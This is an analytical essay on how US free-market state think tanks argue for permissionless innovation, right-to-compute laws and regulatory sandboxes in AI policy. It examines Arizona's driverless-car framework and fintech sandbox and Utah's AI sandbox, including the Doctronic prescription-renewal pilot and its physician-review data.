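# Permissionless Innovation and Regulatory Sandboxes in the AI Advocacy of Free-Market State Think Tanks

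## The state think tanks and their case for light AI regulation

Permissionless innovation is the view that the law should allow new technology by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict it in advance must justify the restriction. In the United States, a loose group of free-market think tanks has argued for this view in state debates over artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that general laws on fraud, discrimination, negligence and consumer protection already cover most of the harm AI might do, and that states should mostly hold off on AI-specific rules. Where an older licensing rule keeps a new product off the market, they want the state to relax the rule in a supervised trial called a "regulatory sandbox". Their opponents lean towards the precautionary approach, under which a developer must show that a technology is safe enough before using it.

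### The network

Many of these think tanks belong to the State Policy Network (SPN). It began in 1986 as the Madison Group, an informal circle of state think tanks and their supporters, and became an independent nonprofit in 1992. By its own count, SPN has grown from 12 state think tanks to 64, covering all 50 states.

The State Policy Network offers its members policy grants, advice on issue campaigns, and help with messaging and lobbying-adjacent work such as "government affairs coaching". It also hosts working groups in which members trade ideas and write toolkits that think tanks elsewhere can adapt. The network's *About Policy Working Groups* lists three groups, none of them on AI: energy, fiscal and regulatory policy, and social welfare.

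The State Policy Network (SPN) "neither directs nor manages" its members' programmes, according to its *Join the Network*. That is the network's own description, and an organisation that makes grants for particular policies has some influence even without giving orders. Still, one member's paper can't be taken as the position of all 64.

State Policy Network (SPN) has two kinds of members. Affiliates are state-based nonprofits that join by invitation, and partners are mostly national or single-issue groups that work with them. As of November 2024, the *SPN Directory* listed as affiliates the Goldwater Institute in Arizona, the Libertas Institute in Utah, the Texas Public Policy Foundation, the Buckeye Institute in Ohio, the Frontier Institute in Montana and the Pelican Institute in Louisiana. It listed as partners the R Street Institute, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), Americans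 for Prosperity and the Cicero Institute. The directory did not include the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group active on AI bills, but SPN has since called the institute a partner and published an article by two of the institute's staff.

### Thierer's argument

Most of the theory comes from Adam Thierer, who developed it at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and later took it to R Street. Both organisations are SPN partners. Thierer did not coin the phrase "permissionless innovation" and says he could not find out who did.

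Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, starts from what he calls the permission question: must inventors get the blessing of officials before they release something new? His default answer is "innovation allowed". Someone who wants to block a technology in advance has to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and society deals with any other problems as they turn up. A later talk of his, on Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), breaks the position into five claims:

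- Innovation matters more than anything else for long-run human well-being.
- People learn by trial and error, and they adapt.
- Restrictions should be the last resort.
- Policy should rest on evidence of concrete harm, and not on worst-case hypotheticals.
- When the state does have to act, flexible responses after the fact nearly always beat rigid controls in advance.

This argument depends heavily on the burden of proof, which settles a dispute only when the evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new technology. So even if two legislators agree on every known fact, the one who accepts Thierer's default will leave most new products alone, while the one who accepts the precautionary default will hold many of them back.

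Thierer writes that permissionless innovation is "not an absolutist position". He accepts precaution where a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and gives restrictions on possessing uranium and bazookas as examples. In the same table, he says precaution generally makes no sense for harms with a "distant / unclear timeline", which are the subject of much of the argument about advanced AI. Biased hiring would not meet his criteria either, since by "tangible" he means physical.

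In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) applies the idea to AI by comparing computing with American telephony and broadcasting. Telephony and broadcasting grew up under licences and price controls, which he blames for decades of stagnation. Computing had no dedicated regulator, and in 1997 the Clinton administration adopted a framework for online commerce under which governments should avoid unnecessary rules. American firms went on to dominate the internet, while more heavily regulated European firms did not. He therefore recommends relying on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer-protection law for AI. The Goldwater Institute uses the phrase "permissionless innovation" for Arizona's approach to driverless cars.

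The internet comparison is suggestive, but it fits poorly with the rest of the case. Thierer wants AI policy to depend on after-the-fact liability, yet Congress had removed a good part of that liability in his best example of success. He credits much of the internet's growth to Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

### A hiring algorithm under existing law

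The practical part of the case for light regulation is to rely on existing law. Cicero Institute's *Guiding Principles for State AI Policy* advises legislators to use tort law and consumer-protection statutes, and to provide legal recourse only when someone has suffered an actual injury. It recommends filling specific gaps with narrow statutes, such as one ensuring that prosecutors can charge people who use AI to generate sexual images of children.

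Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applicants. It selects 200 of 500 white applicants (40%) for interviews, and 100 of 500 equally qualified Black applicants (20%).

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, already applies whether a person or software screens applicants. An employer that chooses software in order to screen out Black applicants is discriminating intentionally. If nobody intended to discriminate but the software relied on something that tracks race, such as a postcode, an applicant can still sue over the unequal effect, and the employer must then show that the screening is job-related and consistent with business necessity. *AI is new — the laws that govern it don't have to be*, from FIRE, a free-speech group and SPN partner, cites guidance from the attorneys general of California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Oregon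 that their states' existing statutes also apply to AI.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, in its original form, added a duty for developers of high-risk systems and the businesses using them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. They had to look for likely harms in advance, reduce them and report on them. An employer under this duty would probably test the software on past applications first, and would see the gap between 40% and 20% before rejecting anyone.

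Every employer with such a tool has to do the extra assessment, even if the tool is fair. R Street's *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy* recounts that Governor Jared Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the Colorado bill. Pelican Institute's *State Legislation on AI* welcomed Governor Glenn Youngkin's March 2025 veto of a similar Virginia bill, HB 2094, which it said would have failed because of the paperwork it required. FIRE worries instead that developers afraid of liability will make their models less useful. It mentions a warning from children's hospitals in Connecticut that vague rules could limit the use of AI in cancer screening.

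None of these sources gives a measured figure for the burden. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025) comes closest to offering a framework. It defines the short-run cost as administration plus lost output, and the long-run cost as the products that never appear. Nobody can count those products, so it is hard to say whether the long-run cost is large or small.

Polis also objected that, unlike ordinary discrimination law, the Colorado law regulates results "regardless of intent". This overstates the difference for hiring, where the federal rule on unequal effects does not require intent either. The Colorado law is new mainly in its timing and paperwork.

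Relying on existing law also has a drawback for applicants. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, while the 40% and 20% figures are in the records of the employer or the software vendor. A person who has no reason to suspect a pattern is unlikely to file a complaint.

### When liability is enough

Economists have a standard way of thinking about this choice. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules before it, and argued that the better tool depends on four things:

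- **Knowledge.** If a firm understands its risks better than the state does, liability has the edge, because the firm can pick its own precautions.
- **Ability to pay.** A firm that could never pay for the full harm has too little reason to prevent it.
- **Escape from suit.** The same goes for a firm whose victims may never sue.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts do their work only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful and careless firms alike.

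Firms have less incentive to prevent harm when they often escape being sued successfully for it. Suppose a tool will do $10 million of harm, and a $2 million audit would prevent it. The audit is worth doing, but if only one such harm in ten leads to a successful claim, the firm expects to pay $1 million and saves money by skipping the audit. A court could restore the incentive by awarding ten times the damage, but only against a firm that has $100 million.

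Shavell's conditions, which he wrote for accidents in general, do not all favor the same approach when applied to AI. The advocates have a good case on knowledge, because developers know far more about their systems than a state agency does. Levine adds that governments often lack the technical staff to enforce new rules well. The advocates also have a point on administrative cost. Thierer compares mandatory algorithmic assessments to the environmental reviews that federal law has required since 1970, which started at a few pages and now average more than 600.

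Hidden harms weaken the advocates' case, and the hiring algorithm is a fair example. So do harms spread over many people, where no single loss is worth a lawsuit. The advocates reply that the law can pool small claims. Thierer lists class actions among his remedies, and FIRE notes that the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, has settled cases over the misuse of AI products under ordinary consumer law. This is a good reply for widespread harms but a weaker one for hidden harms, since a state lawyer also needs some reason to start looking.

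When harm is large and irreversible, the main problem is ability to pay. Damages cannot undo the harm, and they may far exceed the company's assets. Thierer accepts precaution against catastrophes, so the remaining dispute is over how much evidence a state needs before acting. He wants the harm to be probable and immediate. Anyone who thinks a modest chance of a very large loss justifies some precaution will find that standard too strict, and Shavell's conditions do not settle the disagreement.

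The advocates have two more general replies. Cicero argues that established companies end up capturing new regulators and use them to keep out competitors. FIRE quotes President Coolidge's remark that nine troubles in ten run into the ditch before they arrive. Both are reasons for keeping rules narrow, but they don't help the applicant who does not know why she was turned down.

In a follow-up paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using one alone, because regulators know too little and too few of those who cause harm are held liable. For hiring software, this suggests a duty to test for unequal results and disclose them, which would be narrower than the Colorado law and leave the rest to existing civil-rights law. The disclosures would give plaintiffs information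 they now lack. The duty could expand over time, however, as environmental review requirements did.

### The right to compute

Right-to-compute laws turn Thierer's burden of proof into a legal test. Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, explain that these laws usually protect owning and using hardware, software and algorithms for lawful purposes. A government that wants to restrict this must show a compelling reason and choose a narrow means. Fraud committed with a computer remains illegal. The laws are meant to stop regulation of computing itself, such as a rule requiring a family to get special approval to run a powerful AI system on a home server.

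Montana passed the first such law, SB 212, in April 2025. State Senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored it, and Barkley and Chinault credit its success to Tanner Avery and his team at the Frontier Institute, SPN's Montana affiliate. The law also requires a risk management policy for any critical infrastructure facility that an AI system controls. The movement objects to this kind of advance requirement in Colorado, but Montana's applies where a failure could be sudden and very large, which is roughly where Thierer allows for precaution.

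Other states have moved more slowly, with bills still pending in early 2026 in Ohio (HB 392), South Carolina (H. 4657) and New Hampshire (HB 1124). Greg Lawson of the Buckeye Institute testified for the Ohio bill, which has an infrastructure clause like Montana's. The Palmetto Promise Institute, another SPN affiliate, backed the South Carolina bill. New Hampshire's House had already killed a proposal to add the right to compute to the state constitution.

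That defeat matters because an ordinary statute binds agencies and local governments, but a later legislature can amend it or pass an AI law that overrides it. Only a constitutional right would bind the legislature itself. It is also unclear how much the test would block. Barkley and Chinault count the Colorado law as an infringement, but a court might decide that a duty to check a hiring tool for bias hardly restricts anyone's use of a computer. Or it might decide that preventing discrimination is a compelling enough interest, leaving only the question of whether the duty is narrow.

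### Sandboxes, and why anyone needs permission to enter one

Regulatory sandboxes are meant for companies that a right to compute does not help because an older rule already makes their products illegal. Brian Knight, a scholar of financial regulation, defines a sandbox as an official exception that lets a firm test a product before a wider release by offering it for a limited time, to a limited number of customers, under modified rules. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox in 2016, and Arizona opened the first in the United States in 2018. Knight and Mitchell explain in *The Sandbox Paradox* that participating firms usually get some mix of lighter requirements, limits on regulatory liability, advice from officials and quicker decisions.

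A regulatory sandbox seems an odd request from believers in permissionless innovation. A slide presentation by Knight and Mitchell lists "gated access that requires regulator approval" among its features. An official decides who gets in, on what terms and for how long, and any company the official rejects stays under the full rules.

Permissionless innovation and sandboxes are compatible if a sandbox is a second-best remedy. Where no law prevents a company from launching a product, a sandbox would only add a step. But much of the economy requires licences. If only a licensed lawyer may give legal advice, software may not, and a supervised exemption allows more than the status quo even though a company must apply for it. This reading matches the advocates' proposals. Levine points to Utah's sandbox for legal services as a possible template for other states, and Cicero lists sandboxes next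 to the repeal of outdated rules. R Street praises the sandbox in ALEC's model AI act partly because it would help a state learn which regulations are unnecessary.

Even as a second-best remedy, sandboxes have drawbacks. Knight and Mitchell, who themselves favor free markets, warn that a sandbox can be unfair to competitors outside it, who must follow the full rules while a rival does not. There is also little evidence that sandboxes help anyone except the companies in them. Ten years after the British launch, Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, found that the available studies show benefits for participating technology firms but do not establish how sandboxes have affected regulation as a whole.

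Levine would give sandbox participants some protection from liability. If that protection covered claims by injured customers, it would remove the remedy that the existing-law approach depends on. A sandbox consistent with the rest of the argument would therefore waive the licensing requirement but preserve the right to sue. If a trial went well, consistency would also require the legislature to lift the rule for everyone, because otherwise the company that got permission would keep an advantage over those that never applied.

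## Arizona: driverless cars and the first state sandbox

People use the phrase "Arizona model" for two different policies. One is the state's framework for driverless cars, which lets a company put its vehicles on public roads once it certifies a short list of points. The Goldwater Institute, SPN's affiliate in Phoenix, gave this framework the name. The other is the regulatory sandbox that Arizona created in 2018 for financial products. The two policies have different authors and legal designs, and so far only the driverless car framework has brought much AI to the public.

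### The driverless-car framework

Governor Doug Ducey set terms for testing self-driving vehicles in an executive order of August 2015 and updated them in a second order on March 1, 2018. The legislature wrote them into law in 2021. Norman (2025) describes the requirements in *Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona's Free-Market Fast Lane*, written for Goldwater. A vehicle must meet federal safety standards, reduce the risk if its system fails, obey traffic law, and have the usual registration, licensing and insurance.

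A company that wants to run driverless cars certifies these points in writing to the Arizona Department of Transportation, which does not test the cars itself. The department has only the powers specified in the statute. It collects little data routinely, but can demand data and step in when vehicles perform unsafely.

This is not literally permissionless, and Norman himself writes that 13 companies "have obtained permission" from the state. He contrasts this with California, where several agencies must agree and the wait from proposal to deployment has exceeded two years. He also wants states to stop cities from regulating driverless cars, and he criticises a California bill that would have let cities of at least 250,000 people issue their own permits and limit the hours of operation.

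Norman's main evidence on safety comes from Waymo, which had carried passengers over 20 million miles in the Phoenix area by September 2024. He reports that, compared with the average human driver, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, 78% fewer that injured someone and 62% fewer that were reported to the police. Waymo calculates such figures by comparing its crash rate per driverless mile with a benchmark built from human drivers' crash records in the areas where it operates. Norman doesn't make clear whether the percentages are for Phoenix alone or for all of Waymo's cities.

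Newer data support the same conclusion. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, though the second figure is based on a handful of crashes. Several of the researchers work for Waymo.

Waymo's 20 million miles in Phoenix are far too few to compare death rates, since human drivers would be expected to cause about a quarter of one death over that distance, at the American rate of roughly 1.3 per 100 million miles. Waymo's safety record is also hard to credit to Arizona's lighter rules, because the company carries passengers in San Francisco too, under the California permits that Norman dislikes. Arizona has a better claim to have got the cars on the road sooner, which is a substantial benefit if they really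 are this much safer than human drivers.

### The crash in Tempe

Norman does not mention that on March 18, 2018, seventeen days after Ducey's second order, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car had a safety operator behind the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator was looking at her phone, and the board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing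 factors.

The board recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing. Each application would include a plan for managing risk and keeping operators attentive, and a group of experts would assess it. Norman's summary of the 2021 statute includes no such review.

One crash by one company is little evidence about driverless cars in general, and none about Waymo's. It is better evidence about self-certification, because the same rules admitted a company with a strong safety record and a company whose software did not allow for jaywalking, and the state had no step at which it would have noticed the difference. Existing law did lead to consequences afterwards. Ducey suspended Uber's testing, Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Whether the board's proposal would be worth the delay depends on how many careless companies it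 would catch. It would delay all 13 permitted companies, but an application limited to risk plans need not take two years.

### Who wrote the sandbox law

The sandbox began in the office of Mark Brnovich, then Arizona's attorney general. According to *Arizona Becomes First State in U.S. to Offer Fintech Regulatory Sandbox*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, he called for one in a trade newspaper in September 2017, and his staff drafted House Bill 2434. Representative Jeff Weninger sponsored the bill, and Ducey signed it in March 2018.

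Two of the drafters explained their reasons in a law-review article, *First in the Nation* (Watkins, Daniels and Slayton, 2018). It argues that compliance costs force start-ups to raise venture capital early, and notes that California, New York and Massachusetts received 77% of American venture investment in 2016. A state that made it cheaper to start a company might draw some of that money.

They counted about 5,200 restrictions in the main Arizona title on financial services, compared with at least 156,000 in federal regulations for the sector. A state sandbox cannot lift federal restrictions, so they urged federal agencies to grant matching exemptions.

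In 2022 the legislature opened the programme to every industry through House Bill 2731. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2731*, the bill did this mainly by deleting the words that confined an "innovation" to financial products. The bill passed the House 39 to 20. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP-Arizona Lauds Governor’s Action on Universal Regulatory Sandboxes* (2022) welcomed the signing and noted that Arizona was the second state with a universal sandbox, after Utah. The Libertas Institute calls AFP's Arizona chapter "instrumental" in the bill's passage and says that Libertas itself also helped in Arizona.

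None of these accounts mentions the Goldwater Institute, and Norman does not mention the sandbox. Goldwater may have supported either bill informally, but there is no good reason to call it an author of the sandbox. A state official's legal staff wrote the original law, and advocacy groups had a real part in the 2022 expansion.

### How a test works

Suppose a start-up without an Arizona lending licence has built an app that uses AI to decide on small loans. To test the app in the sandbox, it pays $500 and applies to the attorney general, who normally has 90 days to decide. The application has to explain the product, the risks to customers, how the company would compensate them for any harm, and how it would wind down if the test fails. The paperwork is lighter than for a licence, since the sandbox accepts unaudited accounts and a licence requires audited ones.

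The attorney general consults other agencies but decides alone, and the applicant cannot appeal a refusal. The product must also be new, meaning that the attorney general knows of no comparable offering that is widespread in the state. The AI lender could fail this test if similar apps are already common. In a 2022 review of American sandboxes, Eric Peterson of the Pelican Institute objected to such novelty tests because they give the first applicant a near-monopoly.

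An admitted company has 24 months to test. The Arizona House of Representatives' summary of *HB 2434* gives the main limits:

- The customers must be Arizona residents, and there may be at most 10,000 of them. The cap rises to 17,500 for a company that shows it has enough capital and oversight.
- A lender may issue up to $15,000 in one loan and $50,000 in total to one customer.
- A money transmitter may handle $2,500 at a time and $25,000 in total per customer, or $15,000 and $50,000 with special approval.
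- Before the first transaction, the company must give each customer the required disclosures, in English and Spanish, and get an acknowledgement.

The usual interest caps still apply. On a $5,000 loan, the start-up could charge 36% a year on the first $3,000 and 24% on the rest, the same as a licensed lender. If the borrower repaid nothing for a year, the interest would come to $1,560.

At least 30 days before the test ends, the company must give notice that it is leaving or ask for up to another year to obtain a licence. If it leaves, it has 60 days after the test period to stop serving customers. The attorney general can also remove a company early on reasonable suspicion of fraud or crime. The programme expires on July 1, 2028.

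The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the Consumer Fraud Act and other general state laws apply to participants. Arizona therefore waives the licensing requirement but still enforces its fraud law, roughly in line with the existing-law approach. The term "universal" slightly overstates the sandbox's scope, since it still excludes securities trading, insurance and pure deposit-taking.

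Consumer advocates still objected. The Arizona Banker (2019) reported that Jean Ann Fox told a legislative committee that companies could now choose which agency would regulate them. "Toddlers play in sandboxes and grownups play by the rules," she said. Supporters replied that new competitors would drive bad actors out. Fox's worry is partly justified, because the attorney general's office both promoted the programme and polices it. But companies that choose the sandbox also accept caps that licensed rivals do not face.

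### Thirteen firms and no AI

As of June 2025, *Sandbox Alumni*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, listed 13 firms that had entered and left the sandbox. Three entered in 2018, five in 2019, two in 2020, one in 2021 and two in March 2022. All offered financial products, including car-title loans without a credit check, coins preloaded with bitcoin, and a payment system for medical marijuana sellers.

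The list describes none of the products as AI. The closest is ENIAN's "algorithm-based evaluation tool" for investors in solar and wind projects. All 13 firms entered before the universal version took effect on September 24, 2022, so the expansion to every industry had produced no alumni almost three years later, though the list would not include a firm that was still testing. The Arizona Attorney General's Office was still inviting applications in May 2026 on its *Welcome To Arizona's Regulatory Sandbox* page.

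Five firms stayed for the full two years or slightly longer, and the other eight left sooner. The list doesn't include their reasons. A firm that leaves after six months, as the lender WiseTack did, may have obtained a licence or given up. The law makes the company's filings confidential, with some exceptions, so an outsider can't easily find out which.

BrightFi's story is better known. The firm, which helps banks offer cheap digital accounts to people without bank accounts, moved its headquarters from Ohio to Arizona because of the sandbox. It told Peterson that the test had lowered its regulatory costs when money was tightest. The drafters hoped for results like this, but the account comes from a satisfied participant, and the Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Arizona’s fintech sandbox* found no information on the programme's effect on growth or jobs.

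Peterson was disappointed by how few firms joined the sandbox. He counted only one new entrant after 2019. The official list shows three by the time he wrote, but that is still a drop from the first two years. He suggested that the pandemic or the caps on customers and loans might explain it. The most common request from the participants he interviewed was for reciprocity, so that a test in one state would count in another. A two-year test with 10,000 customers in one state may be of little use to a company that needs a national market.

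Later attempts to change the sandbox concerned digital currency. The governor vetoed a 2024 bill to change the definition of innovation for blockchain products. In 2025 she vetoed another that would have renamed the sandbox the "Financial Technology, Digital Assets and Blockchain Sandbox Program". The Arizona State Senate staff's summary attributes the 2025 veto to objections from county treasurers.

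### What the British data add

Thirteen firms are too few for a statistical study, so advocates turn to evidence from Britain. Watkins and his co-authors cited first-year results showing that about 90% of the firms that tested there were going on to a wider launch, and that at least 40% of products in the first group attracted investment during or after the tests. These figures have no comparison group. The British regulator picked firms that looked ready, and many of them might have launched and raised money without the sandbox.

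Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues used a better method in *How Regulatory Sandboxes Help Fintechs Raise Funding* (2021) and the working paper behind it. They compared the capital firms raised before and after entering a sandbox with the capital raised by firms that did not enter. Entrants raised about 15% more, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about 50%.

The sandbox may have admitted firms that were already better. To account for this, the researchers compared firms the regulator admitted in earlier batches with firms it admitted later, a fairer comparison because both groups were good enough to be accepted. They also matched entrants with similar firms that never took part. Both checks gave similar results, which makes it fairly likely that the sandbox itself helped.

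It is less clear that the effect would carry over to Arizona. A British firm that does well with the national regulator can serve the whole country, while an Arizona firm has 49 more states to deal with. The findings also do not measure consumer safety. Investors may pay more for a firm because its legal position is now clear, whether or not its customers are better off. Cornelli and colleagues did not compare complaints, defaults or losses among sandbox customers with those among customers of similar firms outside, as a study of safety would have to do.

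### Data centres and the 2026 vetoes

Goldwater's more recent work on AI concerns data centers, and as with driverless cars, it wants state law to restrain the cities. In *Data Centers*, Springman and Beard (2026) want the state to streamline zoning and permits. They cite a projection that data center capacity around Phoenix will grow by 553%, to about 5,340 megawatts. Phoenix, Mesa and Tucson have responded with restrictions, and Springman and Beard argue that some of these expose the cities to claims under Proposition 207, a 2006 ballot measure that requires governments to compensate owners when a rule reduces the value of their land.

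Their argument from property rights is stronger than their argument about electricity. They point out that Virginia has below-average electricity rates despite its many data centres, and conclude that state energy policy drives prices. But Virginia's rates might have been even lower without the data centres, and comparing states cannot show whether that is so. They also credit Arizona's growth partly to tax incentives that the state introduced in 2013 and expanded in 2016, which do not fit easily into "a free market model".

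In the legislature, the clearest attempt to write permissionless innovation into AI policy was House Bill 2592, sponsored by Representative Wilmeth. It directed state agencies to find uses for AI and to remove rules that needlessly restrict it. It also barred them from making any AI-specific rule unless the legislature had expressly authorised one to address a particular harm. Without that authorisation, an agency could not have used its general powers to regulate, for example, automated decisions on insurance claims. An authorised rule had to be the least restrictive means available, have benefits that clearly outweighed its effects on innovation and competition, and create no barrier to entry. AZ AI Agenda, a newsletter on the state's AI politics, discussed the bill alongside a toolkit from ALEC that recommends permissionless innovation.

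Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed the bill on June 19, 2026. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2592*, she said it duplicated work the state was already doing and would create barriers to the efficient and responsible adoption of AI. Neither reason, as briefly summarized there, directly addresses the limit on new rules.

The same day, the governor vetoed House Bill 2311, a bill to regulate chatbots that had passed the Senate with no votes against. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*, the bill would mainly have required operators to tell users they were talking to an AI, take reasonable measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation of minors, and adopt a protocol for users who mention suicide. Only the attorney general could have sought penalties, which were set at $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator.

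Hobbs objected that the bill prohibited families from suing, limited their damages and restricted the state's own power to act. The bill did say that its requirements could not support a private lawsuit under any other law, so a family suing a chatbot company for negligence could not have relied on the company's violation of those requirements. On that narrow point, her reason for the veto was closer to the existing-law approach than the bill was.

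## Utah: AI tests under negotiated exemptions

Utah created a universal sandbox through House Bill 217 in 2021, before Arizona created its own. The Libertas Institute, SPN's Utah affiliate, championed the law, which let companies in any industry ask the state to suspend a rule for a trial. Three years later Utah set up a second programme only for AI, through which AI products have reached patients.

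Libertas's part in the second programme is less clear. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) credits Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the AI Policy Act of 2024 (SB 149). The two programmes' shared reliance on temporary exemptions does not show that Libertas drafted the AI law.

Utah never relied on existing law alone, because SB 149 also contained new rules. The law requires businesses to disclose their use of AI to consumers in certain circumstances and holds regulated occupations such as medicine to a separate standard, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals*.

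### How an agreement works

Utah grants exemptions through a "regulatory mitigation agreement", a contract that adjusts how a named rule applies during a test. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended, the company signs it with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the head of the agency that regulates the activity. The company must first show five things:

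- It has the technical skill to use the AI responsibly.
- It has enough money to meet its obligations during the test.
- The product offers potentially substantial consumer benefits that "may outweigh" the risks of relaxing enforcement.
- It has an effective plan to monitor and minimise those risks.
- The scale, scope and length of the test are limited to suit the risks.

The "may outweigh" standard is easy to meet. *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, describes a stricter test, in which the likely benefits do outweigh the risks. The financial requirement partly addresses Shavell's concern about firms that could never pay for the harm they cause, though the statute sets no minimum for capital or insurance.

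Each agreement must specify the limits on use, the safeguards, the relief granted, the disclosures to consumers and the reports the company owes the state. A test can initially last up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The office must audit participants regularly. It can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and it can immediately remove a company that breaks the law or the agreement. Any law that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify stays in force.

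Utah negotiates terms case by case, while Arizona's statute fixes most of them in advance, including the customer cap. Negotiation suits products as different as a therapy app and a prescribing system, but it makes the public's protection depend on how well a small office bargains.

HB 320, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), revised the programme and took effect on May 6 that year. It added the second extension, let courts, public schools, universities and local governments sign agreements, and made caps on the number of users optional.

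HB 320 also created the "joint interpretation agreement", which clarifies how a law applies to an AI product without waiving it. Suppose a company sells software that marks possible cavities on X-rays, and it is unclear whether a hygienist who shows the marks to a patient is making a diagnosis that only a dentist may make. The company, the office and the licensing agency could agree on an answer in writing. This gives the company less than an exemption would, and is closer to the existing-law approach. But the statute does not make the answer binding on a court that hears a patient's lawsuit.

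### The Doctronic agreement

Doctronic runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. It wanted its AI to renew prescriptions, which Utah law reserves for licensed practitioners. In October 2025, Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed an agreement on the terms of a pilot, though the document is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026.

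A patient whose prescription for blood-pressure tablets has run out, for example, proves her identity and photographs the bottle, and the software checks the details against Surescripts, a national prescription database. The AI then asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and whether she has had side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses or lab tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not change her dose or start a new drug. It must pass the case to a physician if the information conflicts or the case is complex, and she or her pharmacist can also request one.

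To make this legal, the state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. It also relaxed several telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The relief covers only Utah residents and 192 listed drugs, which include statins, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners but no controlled substances.

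Physician review becomes lighter in three phases:

- **Phase One.** For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase Two.** For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- **Phase Three.** Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, has a stricter agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, it sets the required rate of physician agreement with the AI at more than 98% for the first 250 requests and more than 99% for the next 1,000.

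Doctronic must report monthly on approvals, denials, physician agreement and complaints, and include a random sample of redacted cases. It must also report bad health outcomes from renewals, but only those "of which Participant becomes aware". That is a weak check, because a patient hospitalized with a bad reaction has no particular reason to tell the company that renewed her prescription.

### The right to sue

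On paper, the agreement relaxes the licensing rule but leaves injured patients every legal remedy they had before. A consistent advocate of existing law should want liability handled this way.

Doctronic's own terms of service, however, denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026). The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical licensing board, lists updated terms among the changes to the pilot.

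A court might have refused to enforce those terms, but an injured patient would first have had to challenge them. The terms were publicly posted, yet the office did not raise the problem until four months after launch. A state that relies on lawsuits to police a sandbox therefore has to read the company's contract with its customers as well as the state's own agreement with the company. Even then, that agreement may leave gaps. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites a commentary by Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, who found it unclear how far Doctronic would be held responsible for prescribing errors that injure patients.

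### The company's figure and the state's figures

Deseret News (2026) reported at launch Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* repeats the figure, which comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The treatment plans agreed in 99.2% of cases and the top diagnosis in 81%. Two of the study's authors are Doctronic's founders. Planning urgent care is also a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug she has taken for years.

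The state's data concern actual renewals. The office published results for the first five months in May 2026, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises them:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician.
- The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information.
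- Either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.
- When the AI passed a case on, physicians thought it was right to do so 69% of the time and overly cautious 31% of the time.

If 250 patients requested renewals, the AI would recommend 180. The first physician would question about 16 of those renewals, and about 5 would satisfy neither reviewer. The AI would send the other 70 patients to a physician, about 22 of them unnecessarily.

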